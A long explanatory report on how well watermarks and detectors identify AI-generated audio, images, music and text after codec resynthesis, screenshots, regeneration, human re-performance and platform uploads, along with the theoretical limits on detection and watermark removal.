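Three studies from 2026 tried to make watermarks survive resynthesis by changing the codec's latent representation instead of the finished sound. If the watermark is part of what a codec preserves, resynthesis should preserve it too.

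Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, use a deliberately simple design that encodes a clip with EnCodec, adds a pattern that depends only on a 16-bit message, and decodes the result. Wu and colleagues also hide 16 bits, but use a different speech codec and spread the message over all eight of its codebook layers. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, build their own codec-like network and hide 32 bits in it.

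Only the first two studies ran older watermarks for comparison. Wu and colleagues tested five on 2,620 utterances. Their detection score, unlike a true-positive rate, averages the detector's confidence in the right answer over both watermarked and clean clips, so 0.50 is chance and 1.00 is perfect.

| Change to the audio | WavMark | AudioSeal | Three other older watermarks | Wu and colleagues' watermark |
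|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 ordinary conditions | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.98 |
| Speed change (one of the 12) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.90 |
| EnCodec, three compression levels | 0.50 | 0.61–0.84 | 0.50–0.77 | 0.89–0.98 |
| DAC, two versions | 0.50–0.55 | 0.60–0.98 | 0.52–0.82 | 0.98–1.00 |
| A codec that compresses much further | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.50 |

The last column gives scores for the better of the two versions that Wu and colleagues trained. That version recovered only 82% of the message bits after speed changes, which Wu and colleagues still describe as a challenge for every method.

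Brulec and colleagues found a similar gap on 2,000 three-second clips. After one pass through EnCodec at high quality, they detected AudioSeal in 100% of clips and their own watermark in 99.9%. After four passes, the rates were 11.2% and 89.3%. But by then they could recover all 16 bits of the message correctly from only 24.6% of clips with their own watermark. They did not detect WavMark in any clip, even after one pass.

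They also showed that the improvement comes partly from where the watermark sits in the latent representation. A version trained without EnCodec resynthesis was still detectable in 87.0% of clips after four passes. After a single pass, about 46% of the trained pattern remained, compared with 24% of a random pattern of equal strength. Training had found directions in the latent representation that the codec preserves as part of the speech.

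The studies disagree about how well WavMark survives DAC. Juvela detected it in 99.4% of clips and Brulec and colleagues in none. They used different versions of DAC, but the detection rule probably matters more. Juvela scored the share of correct bits, whereas Brulec and colleagues required a 16-bit pattern to match exactly. In Wu and colleagues' test of one version of DAC, 91% of WavMark's bits were correct. If errors were independent, all 16 bits would be right only about 22% of the time, so a largely intact watermark would usually fail the exact-match test.

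All three designs remain weak on some codecs, as the last row of Wu and colleagues' table shows. Brulec and colleagues' watermark did well on DAC, which was not used in training, but they detected it in just 6.9% of clips after another codec not used in training. Hu and colleagues first trained their watermark on ordinary EnCodec resynthesis and on a harsher version that reduces the sampling rate beforehand. Dropping the harsher version from training raised the share of correct bits after ordinary EnCodec from 78.8% to 95.6%, and using EnCodec more often in training raised it to 97.1%. On the harsher version, accuracy stayed close to chance however they trained the watermark. Even with 97.1% of bits correct, only about 39% of 32-bit messages would be completely correct if errors were independent, although error-correcting codes could raise this.

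Sound quality also suffers, because the listener hears speech that a codec has regenerated. On PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of 4.5, Brulec and colleagues' watermarked speech scored 3.32, compared with 4.48 for AudioSeal. EnCodec without any watermark scored 3.89, so the codec caused about half of the loss. In Hu and colleagues' tests, improving robustness to EnCodec lowered the score from 3.73 to 3.51 and then to 3.43.

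False positives can also rise when audio is processed. Brulec and colleagues set their detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, but after they added white noise, it flagged 15.1% of clips without a watermark. AudioSeal's false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 7.6% as EnCodec compressed more heavily. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports that some codecs cause AudioSeal to flag a large share of unwatermarked audio. Interpreting a watermark's survival rate after processing therefore requires the false-positive rate on unwatermarked audio processed the same way.

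### Surviving the codec or the room

A watermark that survives many neural codecs may still be hard to detect after room echo. Juvela trained a new watermark using two codecs that compress very heavily. It was detectable in 62.6% and 77.2% of clips after encoding with two newer codecs not used in training, where AudioSeal and WavMark had failed almost completely. But with simulated room echo, the rate was 25.4%, far below AudioSeal's 81.7%. The same design without codec training reached only 12.7% with echo, so the codec training did not cause the low rate.

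The watermark in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* has a similar limitation. It survives repeated codec resynthesis and changes of pitch, but not cropping or very small shifts in timing. A neural codec divides sound into short frames, and a recording that starts partway through a frame produces different codes. Re-recording would normally cause such a shift. After time-stretching, over 98% of the bits in Hu and colleagues' watermark were still correct. They also tested reverberation, but don't report such high accuracy for it.

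It may be possible to improve both robustness and sound quality. *CRAW* (2026) describes software that, like AudioSeal, adds a watermark to finished audio. Training it on neural codecs and other realistic distortions reduced sound quality, but the researchers recovered some of that quality by hiding the watermark more carefully and adding error correction.

Much less is known about the audio watermarks that companies have deployed. Google DeepMind (2023) says it designed SynthID's audio watermark to remain detectable after added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. OpenAI also uses SynthID for its generated audio, and warns that its checking tool may find nothing if a clip is too short or significantly modified. *ScrambleMark* (2026), a paper on removing watermarks, reports success against three commercial speech watermarks, including SynthID. The search found no through-air test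 of research watermarks and no public results for re-recorded SynthID audio.

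## What survives when images and video are copied or regenerated?

Photographing a screen is like re-recording sound from a loudspeaker, and redrawing a picture with a model is like regenerating speech with a neural codec. The best image watermarks survive everyday copying far better than text watermarks survive editing, but redrawing may still remove them.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded railway station. The file has C2PA metadata signed by OpenAI and, if it was made since May 2026, a SynthID watermark in the pixels. A friend posts the picture on a social network, and a stranger takes a screenshot. Someone else displays the screenshot on a laptop and photographs the screen, and another image model redraws the photograph.

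### Upload and screenshot

An image file stores the picture as pixel values and keeps other information, including C2PA metadata, in separate fields. When a social network receives an upload, its software typically decodes the picture and saves smaller copies as new files, which lose the metadata unless the software copies it. To keep a valid C2PA record, the platform has to sign a new one that refers to the original, because the original record's hash no longer matches the changed picture.

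A screenshot loses the metadata because the phone saves only what is on the display. The screenshot still contains the watermark, which is part of the displayed image, although resizing and compression change the pixel values slightly.

OpenAI therefore uses both signals, metadata for its detail and the watermark for its durability. Its checking tool accepts either as proof that OpenAI's tools generated an image. Errors are possible but rare, according to the company's help page.

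In the summer of 2026, a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread across Reddit and X, partly as screenshots. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the fact-checking site Snopes still found the SynthID watermark. The case shows that a watermark can survive this kind of sharing, but not how often it does, because a fake whose watermark had disappeared would not have produced a news story about the watermark.

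### Everyday edits

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system that Google had by then used on more than ten billion images and video frames. Like AudioSeal, it uses two neural networks, an encoder that adds the watermark to a finished picture and a decoder that looks for it. The training problem is to find the encoder f and decoder g that minimize the average of

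ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image and τ is a randomly chosen edit, such as a crop or a colour filter. The decoder should output +1 for an edited image with the watermark and −1 for one without it. The penalty for a wrong output is ℓ. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the watermarked image below a small limit ε. A larger ε makes the watermark easier to detect after edits, but also easier to see.

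The table compares SynthID-O, the version available to partner companies, with four research watermarks in a test of 30 kinds of everyday edit on 10,000 photographs. All figures are true-positive rates, with thresholds set for an average false-positive rate of 0.1% on the most severe edits.

| Watermark | All edits, random strength | All edits, most severe | Spatial changes, most severe | Combined edits, most severe |
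|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 98% |
| WAM | 91% | 83% | 76% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89% | 77% | 52% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 15–16% | 27–28% |
| InvisMark | 70% | 60–61% | 50% | 7–8% |

SynthID-O's detector missed only about 28 images in 10,000, even after the most severe edits. The comparison probably favours Google's system, because Google chose the edits and their strengths and had trained its own networks on a wide range of edits. The test also used still photographs, so the rates may not apply to video.

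As with text, the hidden message is more fragile than the watermark. SynthID-O can hide a 136-bit message in an image, for example to identify the partner company that marked it. After the most severe combined edits, the detector found 98% of the watermarks, but only 89% of the message bits were correct. An investigator could learn that an image has a SynthID watermark without learning which company added it. Error correction, which the test left out, would help.

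Other companies' watermarks can be much more fragile. In July 2026, Reuters generated 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image model and checked them with Meta's detector. The detector verified all 40 originals but missed 55% after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their size, GDN Online reports. With only 40 pictures, the true miss rate could be between about 40% and 70%. Meta's website had said the detector could identify images even after a crop, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the tool was still a preview.

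### A photograph of the screen

The photograph of the laptop is a new file, so it lacks OpenAI's metadata. But it may have its own, because some camera makers have adopted C2PA. The photograph could then carry a signed, accurate record that it was taken with a camera, and a viewer might conclude that the railway station really flooded.

When someone photographs a screen with a phone, the watermark has to survive several changes at once. The phone is usually at an angle to the screen, the picture fills only part of the frame, and glare, blur and the screen's pixel grid alter the colours. OpenAI says that watermarks can withstand screenshots, but its statement doesn't mention photographs of screens. SynthID-O's 98% for combined edits is encouraging, but those edits were made in software and may not resemble the changes a camera makes.

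StegaStamp, a watermark developed in 2020, was designed so that a phone could read a hidden link from a photograph of a picture. That robustness comes with visible flaws, and human raters in Gowal and colleagues' study found more of them from StegaStamp than from any other watermark tested. StegaStamp was also the weakest in the table on severe spatial changes, so a watermark designed for cameras won't necessarily survive heavy cropping or rotation.

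### When another model redraws the picture

Finally, someone gives the photograph to a second image model and asks for the same scene without the glare. The model turns the photograph into a compact numerical summary and generates a new picture from that summary. The new picture still shows a flooded platform and a stranded train, but the model has redrawn the ripples and the brickwork. An invisible watermark consists of changes too small for a viewer to notice, and a model trained to produce convincing pictures is unlikely to reproduce them.

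OpenAI's metadata is also lost, because the second model produces a new file. If that model is Gemini, the file will have Google's watermark. A checker can tell that Google's model processed the picture, but perhaps not that ChatGPT first made it.

How much of the original watermark remains depends on how freely the second model redraws the picture. Some models reconstruct it almost exactly, while others generate most of the detail anew. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust to weak, readily available regenerators, such as autoencoders, which compress a picture and rebuild it. The detection rates in the table cover everyday edits, not redrawing by a powerful model.

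Earlier tests found that regeneration was a serious threat to watermarks. WAVES, a 2024 benchmark, found that regeneration and other deliberate attacks exposed weaknesses in several research watermarks. In "Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference the same year, the winning team removed the watermarks from nearly all the test images with little visible damage. Neither tested SynthID, and the watermarks they used are now at least two years old, so the results are a reason for caution about watermarking in general but can't be used to estimate how well current products would perform.

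Gowal and colleagues define their threat model by what an attacker wants, can access and can afford. The attacker may want to remove a watermark, or to forge one so that an innocent company appears responsible for a picture. Access ranges from submitting images to an online service to having the networks themselves. The researchers aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive at scale, and don't expect perfect security. This is a reasonable defence against mass removal, but it helps less against someone willing to spend money on removing the watermark from a single important picture.

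Google can update the decoder when it learns of a new attack, but it cannot change watermarks in pictures that people have already shared. The researchers also considered storing a numerical fingerprint of every generated image and searching for close matches, as retrieval detection does for text. A redrawn picture may still match its stored fingerprint because it shows the same scene. But a growing database causes the same problem with false matches as it does for text, and storage costs money, so a provider might keep fingerprints for only a limited time. Combining fingerprints with watermarks could also make forgery harder, because a forged picture would need both the right watermark and a match in the provider's records.

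Images have more room for a hidden signal than text does. A 512 by 512 pixel picture has 786,432 colour values, and an encoder can change nearly all of them slightly. A 300-word answer has about 400 tokens, and many of them have no real alternative. An everyday image edit also changes the whole picture a little, while a text edit replaces some of the words that carry the watermark. This helps explain why SynthID-O survives severe filters and crops, whereas swapping a quarter of the words for synonyms hid most of OpenAI's text watermarks. Regeneration reduces the advantage of images because it replaces the fine detail everywhere, as a thorough paraphrase replaces the words.

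### Google's public detector

On October 7, 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website, previously limited to selected testers, to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site checks images, video and audio. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao as covered, with Apple to follow.

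*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that people previously had to check each company's content separately, because Gemini recognized only Google's watermarks and OpenAI's website recognized only OpenAI's. Google's new detection site requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Simons objects that checking a file should be as easy as possible. Logins could help Google limit how many images one person submits, which Gowal and colleagues mention as a defence against attackers, but Google has not given this as its reason for requiring them.

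A positive result means that a participating company's AI created or edited the file. Someone who uses Gemini to remove a litter bin from a holiday photograph may therefore get a positive result for a real scene. Google has said that the detector can highlight the watermarked parts of an image or video, which should help in such cases. OpenAI warns that its own tool doesn't confirm that a picture is accurate or presented in the right context.

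A negative result means only that the detector found no SynthID watermark. The picture may come from a camera, from a model whose developer doesn't use SynthID, or from a model that added the watermark only to later pictures. Editing or regeneration may also have destroyed the watermark. Google can also choose not to watermark certain pictures, such as nearly uniform ones, where the pattern would be hard to hide.

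The number of companies that watermark their images may matter more than further gains in robustness. Suppose half of the pictures a newsroom checks are AI-generated, 60% of those come from companies that watermark, and the watermark survives in 95% of the marked pictures. If the check finds no watermark, the chance that a picture is AI-generated falls from 50% to about 30%. If the watermark always survived, the chance would still be 29%, because most of the AI-generated pictures that the check misses never had a watermark.

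In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organization WITNESS examined 13 large providers of generative AI. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the detectors the two organizations found, only one recognized every test image from its own company's generator.

### Whether platforms show a label

Most people who see the flooded station on social media will never run the file through a detector. They depend on the platform to read the signals in the file and display a label. In March 2026 Indicator published an audit of whether platforms do this, based on more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

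| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about half |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) |

The results were better than in the first audit, from October 2025, when Indicator published 516 posts on the same five platforms and found correct labels on 169. Pinterest did best then, correctly labeling 55% of its posts. Every platform except Instagram had improved by March.

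Indicator didn't try to hide where its material came from, so these failures occurred under favourable conditions. Platforms didn't necessarily delete the metadata in every case. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

Incompatible formats explain many of the missing labels in the second audit. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that OpenAI and Google put their AI notice in C2PA metadata, while Meta's generator uses an older photo metadata format. LinkedIn read the C2PA notices and labelled everything from OpenAI and Google, but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't interpret Google's more complex version of C2PA, so it missed Google's content. LinkedIn and Pinterest could each read the notices from two of the three companies, which probably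 explains why both scored 67%. Instagram appeared to read only the older format.

In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. The file had Content Credentials identifying it as AI-generated. Only YouTube disclosed this to viewers, and its notice was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. One video is not enough to reliably estimate any platform's failure rate.

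IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds of metadata into every file. Instagram could then label pictures from OpenAI and Google, and LinkedIn could label pictures from Meta, without either platform adding support for a new format. The screenshot of the railway station has neither kind, so a platform would still have to check its pixels for a watermark.

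## What remains when a person re-performs machine output?

A screenshot can keep a watermark because the picture is still roughly the one the model made. In human re-performance, a person rewrites, reads aloud, sings or plays what a machine produced. This replaces part of the material entirely, and the evidence that remains depends on which part the person replaces.

| Act | What the person supplies | What can remain from the machine | Evidence that may still apply |
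|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a text in one's own words | Most or all of the wording | Ideas, facts, structure, some phrases | Traces of the watermark, a match with the provider's stored outputs |
| Reading a text aloud | Voice and sound | All the words | Text watermark, text detectors and stored outputs, after transcription |
| Singing or playing a composition | Voice, instruments and sound | Melody, harmony, lyrics, structure | The same tests on transcribed lyrics, the provider's records |

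A person who re-performs machine output makes a new file, so the original metadata doesn't carry over. The new performance also lacks any audio watermark, because the watermark was in the original sound. Stored outputs may still help identify the machine origin, but a search that compares texts can't find a melody.

### Rewriting in one's own words

Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who introduced the green-list watermark, tested human paraphrase in 2023. They asked a small group of graduate students to try to remove the watermark from passages by rewording them while keeping the meaning and approximate length, and they gave prizes for the best rewrites. The watermark was still detectable, but detection took an average of 800 tokens (about 600 words) at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

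That false-positive rate corresponds to a z of about 4.3. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 800 tokens contains about 200 green tokens by chance, and a detector would need to find about 252. Detection therefore required the students to leave only a small surplus, about one extra green token for every fifteen tokens of text. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the same proportional surplus would be detectable in roughly 240 tokens.

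The surplus survived because people who paraphrase tend to leave short runs of words, and sometimes longer fragments, unchanged. These runs keep part of the signal, whereas a single original word among new ones gets a random score.

The researchers also studied watermarked text inside a longer human document, and tried detectors that look for short marked spans. Suppose a 200-word passage has 100 green words where chance would give 50, for a z-score of 8.2. If a person wrote the rest of a 5,000-word report containing that passage, the z-score for the whole report is only about 1.6. Checking each span separately can find the passage, but it also makes a high score more likely to occur somewhere by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter.

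This early result comes from models that are now old and a watermark that noticeably favours certain words. Detecting the gentler watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT may require much more than 800 tokens of rewritten text. OpenAI's published editing test replaced words with synonyms rather than asking people to rewrite a passage. The students also had the text in front of them as they reworded it. Someone who reads a model's answer and later explains the argument to a colleague would probably repeat fewer phrases, even if every idea came from the model.

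### Reading a text aloud

When a person reads a chatbot's answer aloud, any check has to rely on a transcript, and each transcription error damages the watermark as an edit would. If the software mishears one word in twenty and the detector uses three words of context, 81% of the signal remains by Corradetti's formula. The real loss is probably greater, because punctuation marks are tokens too and the transcript may not reproduce them.

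Detectors that judge style may tolerate these errors better. Frohmann, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts*, transcribed songs with speech-recognition software and classified the words. They used about 3,700 human lyrics and 3,600 machine-written ones, in nine languages. Average recall, the share of songs the detector identified correctly, was 94.3% with the original lyrics and 90.7% with the transcripts. The largest drop was in Japanese, from 85.9% to 77.0%.

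However, an AI voice sang all the machine-written lyrics, and all the human lyrics came with their original recordings. The experiment therefore didn't test songs in which a person sings machine-written lyrics. Frohmann, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *Double Entendre*, added speech features from the audio, which made detection more robust to changes in the sound. But those features would also change with a new singer.

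A text watermark would be harder to detect in lyrics than in an essay. Many songs have only a few hundred words, and a repeated chorus adds little evidence because SynthID-Text skips a word when the words just before it have already appeared in the same order.

### What music detectors examine

Most music detectors examine the sound, which a new performance replaces. Many music generators first produce a musical sequence in compressed form, which a component called the decoder then turns into a sound wave. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), researchers at the streaming service Deezer tried to recognize a decoder's output whatever the music. They compressed and rebuilt 25,000 existing recordings with nine decoder settings, then trained a neural network to distinguish the originals from the rebuilt versions, which it did with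 99.8% accuracy. Both versions had the same melody, words and performers, so the network had to rely on traces of the decoding.

This detector can't determine whether a person or a machine composed a song. It labels a human song as artificial once a decoder has reconstructed its audio, and it would label a machine-composed song as genuine if a band recorded it. The researchers left detection of machine-written scores for future work.

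*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), also from Deezer, explains where the traces come from. A decoder turns a much shorter series of numbers into tens of thousands of samples per second, usually in several steps, and each step can add small peaks of energy at evenly spaced frequencies. For example, a step that turns 5,000 values per second into 40,000 can leave peaks at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 kHz. The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's architecture, not on the music it was trained on, and a violinist who plays the same tune doesn't create this pattern.

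The detector averages the frequencies over the whole track, subtracts the smooth background and checks the remaining peaks, mostly between 5 and 16 kHz. Speed changes make this harder because they move the peaks. Playing a track 10% faster moves a peak at 5 kHz to 5.5 kHz and one at 10 kHz to 11 kHz. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues solved this with a logarithmic frequency scale, on which all the peaks move by the same distance (*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, 2026). Their software slides the expected pattern along the scale until it finds the best match, which also shows how much the speed changed. Detection stayed nearly perfect at speeds from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original.

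A new performance has none of the peaks that a detector looks for. Afchar and colleagues found signs that their detector labels a track genuine when it recognizes no decoder. After small changes of pitch, it caught only 1% to 3% of the tracks rebuilt with two common neural codecs, while still classifying 99.4% of the originals correctly. A "genuine" label is therefore very weak evidence of who wrote the music.

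Some research detectors do use musical content. The detector in *Beyond Artifacts* (Han, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines features of the vocals, the audio effects and the structure of the whole song, including rhythm, harmony and the order of its sections. On songs from recent generators, its F1 score was 18.5 points higher than that of the best earlier method. But AI had generated the sound of every synthetic song in the test, and the detector extracted even the structural features from the audio. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that it would recognize a machine's composition played by people.

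Deezer's detector may do more than its papers describe. Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues say in *AI-Music Detection* that the published method is one component of the working version, which has several unpublished layers. SoundGuys describes the tool as identifying anomalies in the audio signal that people can't hear. That approach suits Deezer's main concern, which Manuel Moussallam, its head of research, described to TechRadar as people who use scripts to generate thousands of songs and upload them in batches. More than half of the new tracks uploaded to Deezer each day are now AI-generated, and hiring musicians to re-record them would make mass uploading far more expensive.

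### The song "I Run"

In October 2025, "I Run", a dance track by Haven (the British producers Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue), spread quickly on TikTok. Listeners and record labels began to ask whether the vocals were an AI imitation of the British singer Jorja Smith, who said she wasn't on the track. Beck reports in *The music industry is getting used to AI* that Haven briefly added a hashtag with her name to a post it later deleted.

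Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* describes the voice as the producer's own, altered with AI to sound feminine. According to Complex, Haven acknowledged "AI-assisted vocal processing" but denied using Smith's voice as a reference. In *Jorja Smith's record label hits out at 'AI clone' song*, Haven says it prompted the software only for "soulful vocal samples". It isn't known whether the software's training data included Smith's recordings.

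Streaming services removed the song around November 14, after takedown notices alleging impersonation. Spotify told the Washington Post that the track had violated its impersonation policy. The companies that compile the main British and American charts also suspended it. Haven then recorded the song again with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025). Streaming services carried the new version, which entered the UK Top 40.

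Smith's record label, FAMM, still demanded a share of the royalties and said that both versions infringed Smith's rights, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith's label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track*. FAMM suspects that AI also helped to write the melody and lyrics, and would seek a share of the song's copyright. Walker says that AI only altered the vocals. In a statement reported by Complete Music Update, FAMM also alleges that Haven used the confusion as marketing and that Walker suggested Smith sing on a remix. The reports don't establish that Haven set out to imitate Smith.

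Aragon's recording settled who was singing on the new version, but not who wrote the song or what the software had learned from, because she could have sung the same notes and words whatever the answers. Testing her voice for traces of a decoder wouldn't answer those questions either. Early drafts or dated project files might support Walker's account of the songwriting, and the software's developer could check its training data for Smith's recordings.

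### Is it still AI-generated?

Anthropic has raised the question of whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. The same question arises in music, where the tune, lyrics, voice and instruments can each come from a person or a machine. *The AI music arms race* (2025), a study of detectors, calls for a more careful definition of "AI music".

Musicians have also re-performed an AI song openly. "Through My Soul", credited to a fictitious artist named Enlly Blue, had more than 11 million YouTube views when the composer Adrian Younge recorded a live version with his ensemble and the singer Loren Oden. ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026) also describes Played by Humans, a tool that scans tracks for AI audio fingerprints and gives a stamp to those that pass. Younge's version would presumably pass, and the stamp's name would be accurate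 because people played the song, but a listener would be wrong to infer that people also composed it.

Frohmann and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would pay for a professional recording of machine-written lyrics, because people see little value in such lyrics. Younge's recording weakens that assumption, at least for songs that are already popular.

For copyright purposes, a new singer doesn't change who wrote the lyrics. Frohmann and colleagues note that AI-generated lyrics can't have copyright protection in the United States, so publishers and royalty societies have a reason to identify them even when a person sings them. Stim, the Swedish royalty society, has said that detection tools alone cannot resolve questions of composition and copyright. Spotify instead lets artists state how they used AI, through AI Credits (Fortune, 2026). An artist could credit a human singer and an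 AI-written melody separately, but Spotify would have to rely largely on the artist's word about the melody.

Disclosure rules may depend on human review rather than on how much evidence of machine origin remains. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the EU's AI Act generally requires disclosure of AI-generated text that is published and informs the public about certain topics of public interest. The duty no longer applies if the text has had genuine, documented human review or editorial control by someone with ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. Suppose a newspaper has Claude draft an article about a local election, and an editor checks every claim, changes three words and takes responsibility for it. The article could still carry a strong watermark, but the newspaper wouldn't have to disclose the AI's role under this rule. It would need its records of the review if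 regulators asked why.

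## Could any watermark be impossible to remove?

The evidence so far comes from particular products and designs, so a better design might still work. Theorists have therefore studied what any detector or watermark could achieve. They have proved both limits and guarantees, and which apply depends on what the rewriter knows and can do.

### The limit for detectors without a watermark

A post-hoc detector can only use differences between machine and human writing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a formula. They measure the difference by the total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between how often machine texts and human texts have any one property. If 70% of machine texts and 20% of human texts contain some pattern, for example, TV is at least 0.5. It is 0 when the two kinds of writing are statistically identical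 and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For every possible detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Being flagged by a detector is a property of a text, so the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. On a graph of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, no detector's curve can therefore enter a right triangle whose two shorter sides have length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area from 1 gives the formula.

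With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it is 0.595, not much better than guessing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 51% of the machine text when the TV is 0.5, or 11% when it is 0.1. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

Nobody can measure TV directly for real writing, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve. They support this with experiments on small neural networks that learned artificial sequences of three tokens, and on four sizes of GPT-2, whose vocabulary they collapsed into five groups. The larger models came closer to the text they were imitating. But developers also train chat models to answer in a preferred style, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily write more like a person.

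TV still seems large for unaltered text. Pangram's error-free result in Epoch AI's basic test would be very unlikely unless TV for such passages was close to 1. TV may be much lower for text that someone has altered to look human. A detector's failure on such text doesn't prove that TV is lower, since a better detector might succeed.

### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that small differences add up when a detector can examine many texts. Suppose a model's posts differ from human posts only in a stylistic habit that appears in 55% of the model's and 45% of the human ones, which gives a TV of 0.1. It would be almost impossible to tell from a single post whether the model wrote it. But in 400 posts from one account, the habit would appear about 220 times if the model wrote them and about 180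 times if a person did, with a standard deviation of about 10. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would catch about 95% of the machine accounts.

The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², and a TV of 0.05 would take about 1,600 texts. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two texts from the same source instead of one.

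This argument suits an automated social media account with hundreds of posts, though the evidence becomes weaker if a person writes some of them. It offers little help to a teacher with one essay. The texts also need to be largely independent, and the sentences in an essay are not. The researchers extended the proof to dependent text, but it requires more sentences when the dependence is stronger. The best possible detector in their proof also uses the exact probabilities that a machine and a person would write each text, which no real detector has.

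A watermark avoids the limit by deliberately making machine text different from human text. The total variation distance (TV) between watermarked and human text can be close to 1 even if a reader notices nothing, because the difference depends on the key. The question is whether someone can always remove that difference.

### The theorem against strong watermarks

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without a substantial loss of quality. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as replacing up to a certain share of the words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

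1. The remover can judge how good a response is.
2. The remover can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and enough of these changes can lead from any good response to any other.

In the proof, the remover makes random changes to a marked response and rejects any that lower its quality. After enough changes, the result is nearly independent of the starting text, and therefore of the key used to generate that text. Similarly, the order of a deck of cards after enough random swaps does not depend on how the deck started. A detector would flag the changed response about as often as it flags unmarked text.

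The remover doesn't need to know the key or the watermarking method. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the simpler version of the theorem gives the remover a success rate of about 49.5%, because it makes the second assumption only for responses of at least roughly median quality. If the assumption is extended to nearly all responses, the success rate approaches 99%. The theorem doesn't guarantee that removal takes a practical number of changes, and the number could be enormous.

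The final text only has to answer the prompt as well as the original did, even if its meaning is different. Zhang and colleagues observe that a student would be satisfied with another essay that would get the same grade. This gives the remover much more freedom than paraphrasing does.

The theorem still applies if a provider limits the number of good answers. If a prompt asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, there may be only one good answer, so an attacker can't change it, but the provider has no way to embed a watermark in it either. A watermark with few false positives can mark only a small share of the good answers, so there must be many unmarked ones.

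Other papers prove related limits. According to *CLUE-MARK* (2024), no image watermark can at once be reliably detectable with the key, be undetectable without it, have a very low false-positive rate, and survive every change that preserves quality. *PASA* (2026) describes a more gradual trade-off for text. A watermark that survives more kinds of rewording must treat more texts as equivalent, which leaves fewer distinct choices to carry the signal. This raises the lowest achievable rate of missed watermarks, unless the provider accepts more false positives or a larger change to the model's writing.

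### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on three text watermarks. To test the first, they asked people to compare 795 altered texts with the originals and checked whether automated judges agreed. The best judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 77%. Small error rates matter because the remover makes so many changes. If 1% of the accepted changes introduce a fault, 300 accepted changes leave about three faults.

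A further experiment tested whether altered texts became independent of their starting points. In 4,555 tests, language models had to decide which of two original responses an altered text came from. One model was correct in 98.8% of the tests, and stronger models resolved the rest. The texts were still recognizable even after hundreds of changes.

On average, the process removed the watermark from 26% of the texts. Human reviewers judged about 60% of these apparent successes worse than the originals, which reduced the success rate to about 10%. The success rate stayed below 49% in all 21 combinations of watermark and type of change.

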